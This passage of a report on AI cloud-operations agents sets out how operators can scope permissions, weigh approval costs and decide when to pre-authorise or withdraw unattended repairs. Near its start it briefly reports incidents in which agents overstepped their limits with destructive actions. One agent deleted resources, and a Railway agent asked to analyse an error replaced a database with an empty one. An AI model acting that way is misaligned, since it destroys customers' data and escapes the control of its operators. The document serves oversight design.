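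Excess permission contributed to four of the five incidents, and an operator can remove it without predicting what an agent will get wrong. A token that could manage only web addresses would have stopped Cursor regardless of its reasoning. The exception is Azure SRE Agent, which needed permission to shut down machines to do its job. Only a test of the evidence could have distinguished a good shutdown from a bad one.

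When a safeguard covers only some of the ways a request can arrive, the general fix is to enforce the limit in the system that makes the change, so that it applies to every request.

Four of the five agents deleted something, which AWS's own operations agent refuses to do and Azure SRE Agent blocks for Azure resources. These incidents are therefore an imperfect guide to what the cloud providers' own agents might do. They also don't show how often agents cause damage, since uneventful repairs rarely become news. One unverified report comes closer to the work of an operations agent. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, johanstivenrengifo wrote that the platform's built-in agent had responded to a request to analyse a connection error by replacing a database with an empty one.

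Stale evidence can also cause trouble when a person makes the change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code or AWS. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

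Amazon's explanation is again in dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that somebody removed the reference before the meeting to discuss it. A senior executive also told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop, but Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. Even by Amazon's own account, having the engineer between the AI tool and the live website did not keep the outdated advice from affecting the site.

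## How should an operator decide what to pre-authorise?

Narrow permissions would have prevented most of those deletions, but an agent that repairs services needs permission to change something. Whether it should ask first depends on how often the agent is wrong, how often a reviewer notices the mistake, and how much harm mistakes and delays cause. An operator can estimate all of these, though some only roughly.

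### A procedure for one class at a time

The best candidates are repairs that the team already makes often. siddhigupta (2026), in *From Toil to Trust*, lists restarting unhealthy services, scaling, rolling back failed deployments and correcting known configuration drift. siddhigupta, who works at Microsoft, also suggests that infrastructure teams decide what they want to automate and security teams check the boundaries. The operator can take each candidate through seven steps:

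1. **Define the class** by its operation, its target and the evidence the agent must have. "Restarts" is too broad. "Restart the staging copy of the orders service when two separate monitors have shown it unresponsive for five minutes" is narrow enough to test.
2. **Exclude irreversible and permission-changing actions.** A person keeps these, however well the agent performs.
3. **Run the class behind an approval gate.** Before starting, decide how many runs to collect and what counts as a success.
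4. **Record every outcome**, including whether each rejected proposal would have been right.
5. **Compare the cost of mistakes with the cost of approval.**
6. **Pre-authorise the class with limits**, such as a maximum number of actions a day and an expiry date.
7. **Withdraw the authorisation** when any of a set list of triggers occurs.

Operators should exclude some actions from pre-authorisation before comparing costs, because some losses are too uncertain to estimate. Giving an identity a wider role breaks nothing immediately, but it lets every later action under that identity do more damage. Microsoft lists the role-assignment command among Azure SRE Agent's ordinary write commands and states that only the permissions of the agent's identity constrain the agent's actions. An operator should therefore not give that identity permission to assign roles.

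### When is approval worth its cost?

The cost test needs four quantities:

- **a** is the chance that a proposal is wrong.
- **d** is the chance that a reviewer stops a wrong proposal.
- **L** is the average loss from a wrong action.
- **W** is the cost of waiting and review for one proposal.

If the agent acts without approval, mistakes cost an average of aL per proposal. With approval, every proposal costs W, and the reviewer still misses a share (1 − d) of the wrong ones, which cost a(1 − d)L. Approval is cheaper when:

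W + a(1 − d)L < aL

Subtracting a(1 − d)L from both sides leaves:

**a × d × L > W**

In other words, approval is worth keeping when the loss it prevents is greater than the cost of the review.

Here is an example with invented figures. A production service has slowed down, which costs the company $50 a minute. An engineer takes 11 minutes to wake up, read the request and decide, and that time costs another $60, so W = $610. A wrong restart takes the service down for 40 minutes at $500 a minute, so L = $20,000. The reviewer stops half of the wrong proposals, so d = 0.5. The break-even error rate is:

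a = W ÷ (d × L) = 610 ÷ 10,000 = 6.1%

If the agent is wrong 10% of the time, letting it act alone costs an average of $2,000 per proposal, and requiring approval lowers this to $1,610. If it is wrong 3% of the time, letting it act alone costs $600, and requiring approval raises this to $910.

Most teams already have some of the data they need. They can estimate W from the delay between past requests and decisions. AWS's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes* recommends measuring how long an outage lasts after a change fails. AWS suggests this for improving recovery plans, but the measurement also gives a rough estimate of L, the loss from a wrong action. Teams can estimate d by seeding faulty proposals, and it may be much lower than they expect. Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Using that figure for d raises the break-even error rate in the example to 22.4%.

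That result shows how the test can mislead, because a worse reviewer makes approval less worthwhile without making the agent any safer. Suppose the agent is wrong 20% of the time and the reviewer catches 13.6% of its mistakes. Requiring approval then costs $4,066 per proposal, while letting the agent act alone costs $4,000. The test favours dropping approval, but no sensible operator would accept either cost. The team should improve its reviews or return to recommendation-only mode.

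### What the cost test leaves out

Reviewers also reject good proposals. If they reject 10% of them, and each rejection costs $2,000 in extra downtime, the break-even error rate in the example rises from 6.1% to about 7.9%. The 10% figure is realistic, since volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues rejected 8% to 14% of safe requests.

The test's more serious omission is the risk of rare, very large losses. An average loss of $20,000 per wrong restart could mean that each one costs about that much, or that 99 in 100 cost nothing and the other costs $2 million. The test gives the same result in both cases, but a small company might survive the first and go bankrupt in the second. A trial is also unlikely to reveal the difference, because at an error rate of 6%, the $2 million mistake would happen about once in 1,700 restarts. The operator has to limit such losses in other ways, by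 excluding critical targets, keeping tested backups and capping how many actions the agent can take.

L is probably higher when the agent acts alone, because an engineer who has just approved a restart is awake and may notice that the service hasn't come back. On the other hand, every request uses up some of the engineer's attention, so pre-authorising harmless restarts might help engineers judge the remaining requests. Yan's experiment with fewer requests found no such benefit, however.

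### How many error-free runs are enough?

The operator doesn't know a and has to estimate it from the trial. If each run has the same chance a of being wrong, and the runs are independent, the chance that all n runs go well is (1 − a)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − a)ⁿ = 0.05, so **a = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

If the true error rate were above this bound, a perfect record would happen less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call it an upper bound at 95% confidence. For more than about twenty runs, 3 ÷ n is a good approximation of the bound, where n is the number of runs.

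| Error-free runs | Upper bound on the error rate | Time needed at two runs a week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7% | 2 weeks |
| 8 | 31.2% | 4 weeks |
| 20 | 13.9% | 10 weeks |
| 48 | 6.05% | 24 weeks |
| 100 | 3.0% | 50 weeks |

After 20 clean runs in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on the agent's error rate is 13.9%. That is more than twice the break-even rate of 6.1%, so the team keeps the approval step. An agent that is wrong one time in ten has a 12% chance of producing 20 clean runs. The team needs 48 clean runs in a row to bring the bound below 6.1%.

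A good agent can easily fail this test. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time has a 38% chance of completing 48 runs without an error. If the team allows one error, it needs 76 runs to reach the same bound. The team should choose between the two tests before it starts, because extending the trial from 48 runs to 76 after an error gives a bad agent a second chance. That raises the risk of passing an agent at the break-even rate from about 5% to 7.5%.

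Requiring 95% confidence is arguably too strict. The cost test compares averages, so an operator could use the average estimate of a instead of the upper bound. An operator who starts out considering every error rate from 0% to 100% equally likely would estimate the rate at 1 in 22, or 4.5%, after twenty clean runs. That is below 6.1%, and on the same basis the operator could have pre-authorised the action after only 15 clean runs.

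For a production service, the stricter bound still seems better. The average estimate depends on the starting assumption, L is partly a guess, and the average may hide a rare disaster. Going from 20 to 48 runs adds at most 28 × $610 = $17,080 in reviews, which is less than the cost of one wrong restart. For a staging service, where a mistake costs little, the looser estimate is easier to defend.

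### Which runs count?

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but cloud faults are often related. If a memory leak makes a service fail six times in one night, six successful restarts show only that the agent can handle that leak. Counting incidents is safer. If 48 restarts came from 12 incidents, the operator should treat them as 12 runs, which gives a bound of 22.1%. The trial also has to resemble the conditions in which the agent will later work, so a clean record from a quiet August is weak evidence of how the agent will perform in the week before Christmas.

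The team should judge each run by its outcome, not by whether someone approved it. For a restart, success could mean that the service recovered, the fault didn't return within a day, nothing else changed, and a later check of the logs supported the diagnosis. A wrong proposal counts as an error even if the reviewer rejected it, because *a* measures the agent alone. If the team leaves out rejected proposals, a careful reviewer will make the agent look better than it is.

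In October 2026, AWS added a feature that reviews a completed investigation and gives an overall verdict of "helpful" or "not helpful". In November, it documented automatic reviews of a sample of investigations. These reviews could help a team find cases to examine, but the verdict can't replace checking the service, because a helpful investigation can still end in a bad repair.

An update to the model restarts the count, because the 48 runs tested the previous version. The new model is probably better overall but may be worse at this repair. The count also restarts when someone changes the agent's instructions or tools. The same may apply when an engineer switches models within one product. Since July, AWS has let engineers choose between "Smart", "Balanced" and "Fast" models for a chat, and a trial on "Smart" is weak evidence about "Fast".

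Memory is harder to handle. AWS's agent now records lessons from corrective feedback on past investigations, and Azure SRE Agent's wrong shutdown followed a remembered case. A team that restarted the count after every new memory would never finish. A workable compromise is to restart the count only when the model, instructions or tools change, and to have someone read any new memory that concerns the class.

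Repeating 48 live runs after every update may be impractical, too. Since November, AWS has let operators replay a past investigation and compare the results, a quick way to check whether an update has damaged the agent's diagnosis. But a replay shouldn't count as a new run, because it doesn't test the repair and the agent's memory may already contain the answer.

Narrow classes are therefore slow to test. A company with ten staging services, each restarted twice a month, would need two years to collect 48 runs for any one of them. Pooling all ten would shorten that to about ten weeks, but the company would have to assume that the agent is equally reliable on each. That assumption may be fair for services that run similar software, but it wouldn't be if the company added a database server to the group to finish sooner.

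### Is two to four weeks of watching enough?

Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode and observe the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks. Once they find "patterns you consistently approve", it advises switching those triggers to Autonomous mode.

There is a good case for this advice. It is simple enough that teams may follow it, and it applies automation to particular triggers instead of the whole agent. Four weeks of observation also covers weekly jobs and usually the end of a month. Staying in Review mode forever isn't a safe default, because reviewers who see too many requests stop reading them.

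For frequent faults with small losses, four weeks can be long enough even by the stricter statistical test. For example, a staging service with invented figures of L = $300, W = $30 and d = 0.5 has a break-even error rate of 20%. After 14 clean runs, the upper bound on the error rate falls below 20%, and a fault that occurs every other day would produce those 14 runs in four weeks.

The advice works much less well for the production example. A service that fails twice a week gives the team between four and eight runs in Microsoft's period, so even a perfect record leaves an upper bound of at least 31%. To collect 48 runs in four weeks, the team would need to restart the service twelve times a week. If it fails that often, the team should probably fix it instead of deciding whether to pre-authorise restarts.

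Consistent approval is also weaker evidence than consistent success, because reviewers can miss mistakes. Suppose an agent is wrong 10% of the time, and its reviewer stops half of its mistakes and never rejects a good proposal. The chance of twenty approvals in a row, which the team would see as a pattern it consistently approves, is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of the mistakes, the chance rises to 76%.

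A team with only approval records can allow for the mistakes its reviewers miss if it knows d, the share they catch. If they catch half, the team would need 97 consecutive approvals to bring the bound on a, the agent's error rate, below 6.1%, twice as many as with outcome checks. Without an estimate of d, approvals alone put no useful limit on the agent's error rate.

The team may also authorise more than it has observed. If it approves twenty restarts and then switches that trigger to Autonomous, it authorises changes it has never tested, such as resizing the app. An allow rule for restarts avoids this.

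Microsoft's advice is therefore a good first stage. The team can use the two to four weeks to learn which repairs the agent proposes and choose a class of repair to consider. It should then decide whether to pre-authorise that class based on the number of separate incidents and their outcomes, and limit any authorisation to one operation on named targets.

### Sample rules for four actions

The table applies the procedure to four actions. The limits are starting points for a team to adjust and don't come from any study.

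| | Restart a staging service | Restart a production service | Change a network route | Delete a database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The agent, after 14 clean runs | An engineer, until 48 clean runs | An engineer, every time | A person, who also carries it out |
| Evidence needed | Two monitors agree, with readings under five minutes old | The same, plus a healthy second copy and no release in progress | The previous route, who changed it and why | The owner's written request and a list of what uses the database |
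| Rate limit | One per half hour, three a day | One a day | One per approval | None for the agent |
| If it goes wrong | Call the team if the service isn't back in five minutes | Send traffic to the second copy and wake an engineer | Put back the saved route | Restore a backup that somebody has already tested |
| Expiry | The rule ends after 90 days | Once pre-authorised, the rule ends after 30 days | An unused approval ends after ten minutes | Not applicable |
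| If evidence is missing | Stop and leave a note | Stop and wake an engineer | Stop and wake an engineer | Stop |

The rule for restarting a staging service uses the figures from the example where mistakes cost little, so a team whose mistakes cost more would need a longer trial. The rate limit stops the agent from restarting the service repeatedly after a bad diagnosis. If one restart hasn't fixed the fault, a second probably won't, and each restart destroys evidence. The rule also needs a check that nobody is using the service for a customer demonstration.

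**Restarting a production service** needs more runs and a way to keep serving customers if the restart fails. Nobody can undo a restart, so "rollback" means moving traffic to a healthy copy. The limit of one restart a day also caps the expected damage. With L = $20,000, an agent that misreads a broken monitor all night can cause one $20,000 loss before an engineer takes over, whereas without the limit it might restart every production server.

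**Changing a network route** still needs approval because most teams will never collect enough evidence to pre-authorise it. A team that repairs five routes a year would need almost ten years to reach 48 runs, and the agent's model would change many times in that period. The person approving should see the old and new routes side by side. Before the change, the agent or a script should save the old route so that an engineer can restore it even if the agent stops working. AWS similarly recommends procedures that return a system to a known good state, and monitoring that helps a team decide quickly whether to roll back.

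A saved route is safe to restore only if it was right in the first place. As with the deleted firewall rule, the audit log doesn't show why somebody made the earlier change, so the approver may have to phone that person.

**Deleting a database** should stay with a person, because the possible loss is unacceptable however well the agent does in a trial. AWS's agent refuses deletions and Azure SRE Agent blocks them, but the operator should also withhold permission to delete. Microsoft says the Azure agent checks for management locks before it modifies a resource and can't modify one with a ReadOnly lock, so an operator could lock the production database and the main route table. But engineers would also have to remove the lock before making their own changes, and someone would have to remember to put it back.

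The operator will have to build some of these rules. On Azure, an allow rule can name the staging service while its response plan stays in Review mode. Microsoft's rule format lists what to allow, ask about or deny, but has no field for an expiry date or a maximum number of calls, so the operator needs a scheduled job to remove old rules and a hook to count recent restarts and check the evidence. Google's background agent makes no changes, so on Google Cloud even the staging restart needs a person in the chat.

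### Does AWS allow any unattended changes yet?

The staging rule doesn't fit AWS's August 2026 design either, because no writes could run unattended. When Takayama switched the feature on, the settings screen showed the message "Every change needs your approval."

This still appears to be true. AWS's record of documentation changes up to 2 December lists no writes that an agent can make unattended, and it describes mitigation plans as running one stage at a time in chat. Since September, an outside event has been able to start a custom agent with nobody present, but AWS hasn't announced any exemption from approval for agents started this way. The record could omit a detail, but AWS would hardly introduce unattended changes to customers' systems without mentioning it.

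An AWS operator who wants unattended staging restarts can have the alarm start a scripted runbook instead. The script checks both monitors, confirms that it hasn't restarted the service in the last half hour, and then restarts it. The agent can investigate the cause at the same time using its read access.

A script is worth considering as an alternative to an agent on any cloud. Once a team has fixed the operation, the target and the evidence, a language model may have little left to decide, and a script will do the same thing every time. An agent is more useful when recognising the fault takes judgement, for example when the service responds to health checks but gives customers wrong answers. In that case, the agent's diagnosis is also the hardest part to check with a rule.

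AWS Greenlight, in preview since 1 December, could make the limits more dependable. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that customers write the rules and the service proves mathematically that their agents can't break them. AWS presents this as a way to avoid having people review every important decision. Operators shouldn't assume that Greenlight works with AWS Ops Agent.

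Even if they do, a proof would help with only part of the cost test. Proving that an agent can never touch a production database reduces *L*. It doesn't reduce *a*, because an agent can follow every rule and still restart a healthy service. The proof also helps only if the customer wrote the right rule. If the customer labels a production server "staging", a rule that allows restarts of staging servers will let the agent restart it, even if the rule is perfectly enforced.

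### When to withdraw the authorisation

The team should write down the triggers for withdrawal before it pre-authorises a class, since it will be tempted to make excuses for an agent that has been saving it work. A withdrawn class goes back behind the approval gate. Reasonable triggers include:

- The agent takes a wrong action, even if it causes no damage.
- The agent reaches its rate limit.
- The provider changes the model, or someone changes the agent's instructions or tools.
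- A monitor that the rule relies on fails, or the team replaces it.
- The target becomes more important, for instance because customers start using it.
- The expiry date passes without a fresh review.

The team should suspend a pre-authorised class after its first error, even a harmless one, because the error may have a cause that will recur that night. It can then calculate whether to go back to approval. Suppose the agent completes 48 clean runs, the team pre-authorises the class, and the first error comes on run 60. The upper bound on the error rate is then 7.7%, which is above the break-even rate in the production example and supports going back to approval. If the first error comes after run 76, the bound is still below 6.1% and the team could justify continuing to pre-authorise the class.

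Some triggers should work without a person. Delta Air Lines built a switch that blocks traffic to an AI agent within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold, according to MarketBeat. Delta's agents currently work under human supervision, so the switch is an extra safeguard. A cloud team could use a similar switch to stop all unattended restarts when a restarted service fails to recover. Such a switch helps only with failures that the score reflects, so it would miss an unnecessary restart if the service came back afterwards.

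The team also needs to know that if it withdraws a pre-authorisation, the change will take effect. On Azure, changing the agent's global mode to Review can leave existing scheduled tasks in Autonomous mode. A global deny rule for the restart command is faster and covers every conversation, unless a hook overrides it. Removing the agent's write access is stronger still. The team should practise its chosen method in a test environment, then check that the agent can't restart anything.

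Finally, withdrawing pre-authorisation returns decisions to people who may not have approved a restart for months. An operator can keep them in practice by sending a random tenth of the pre-authorised actions for approval anyway. With W = $610, this adds an average of $61 per action. It also gives the team a regular sample of proposals to examine before they run, so it doesn't rely only on what it notices afterwards.
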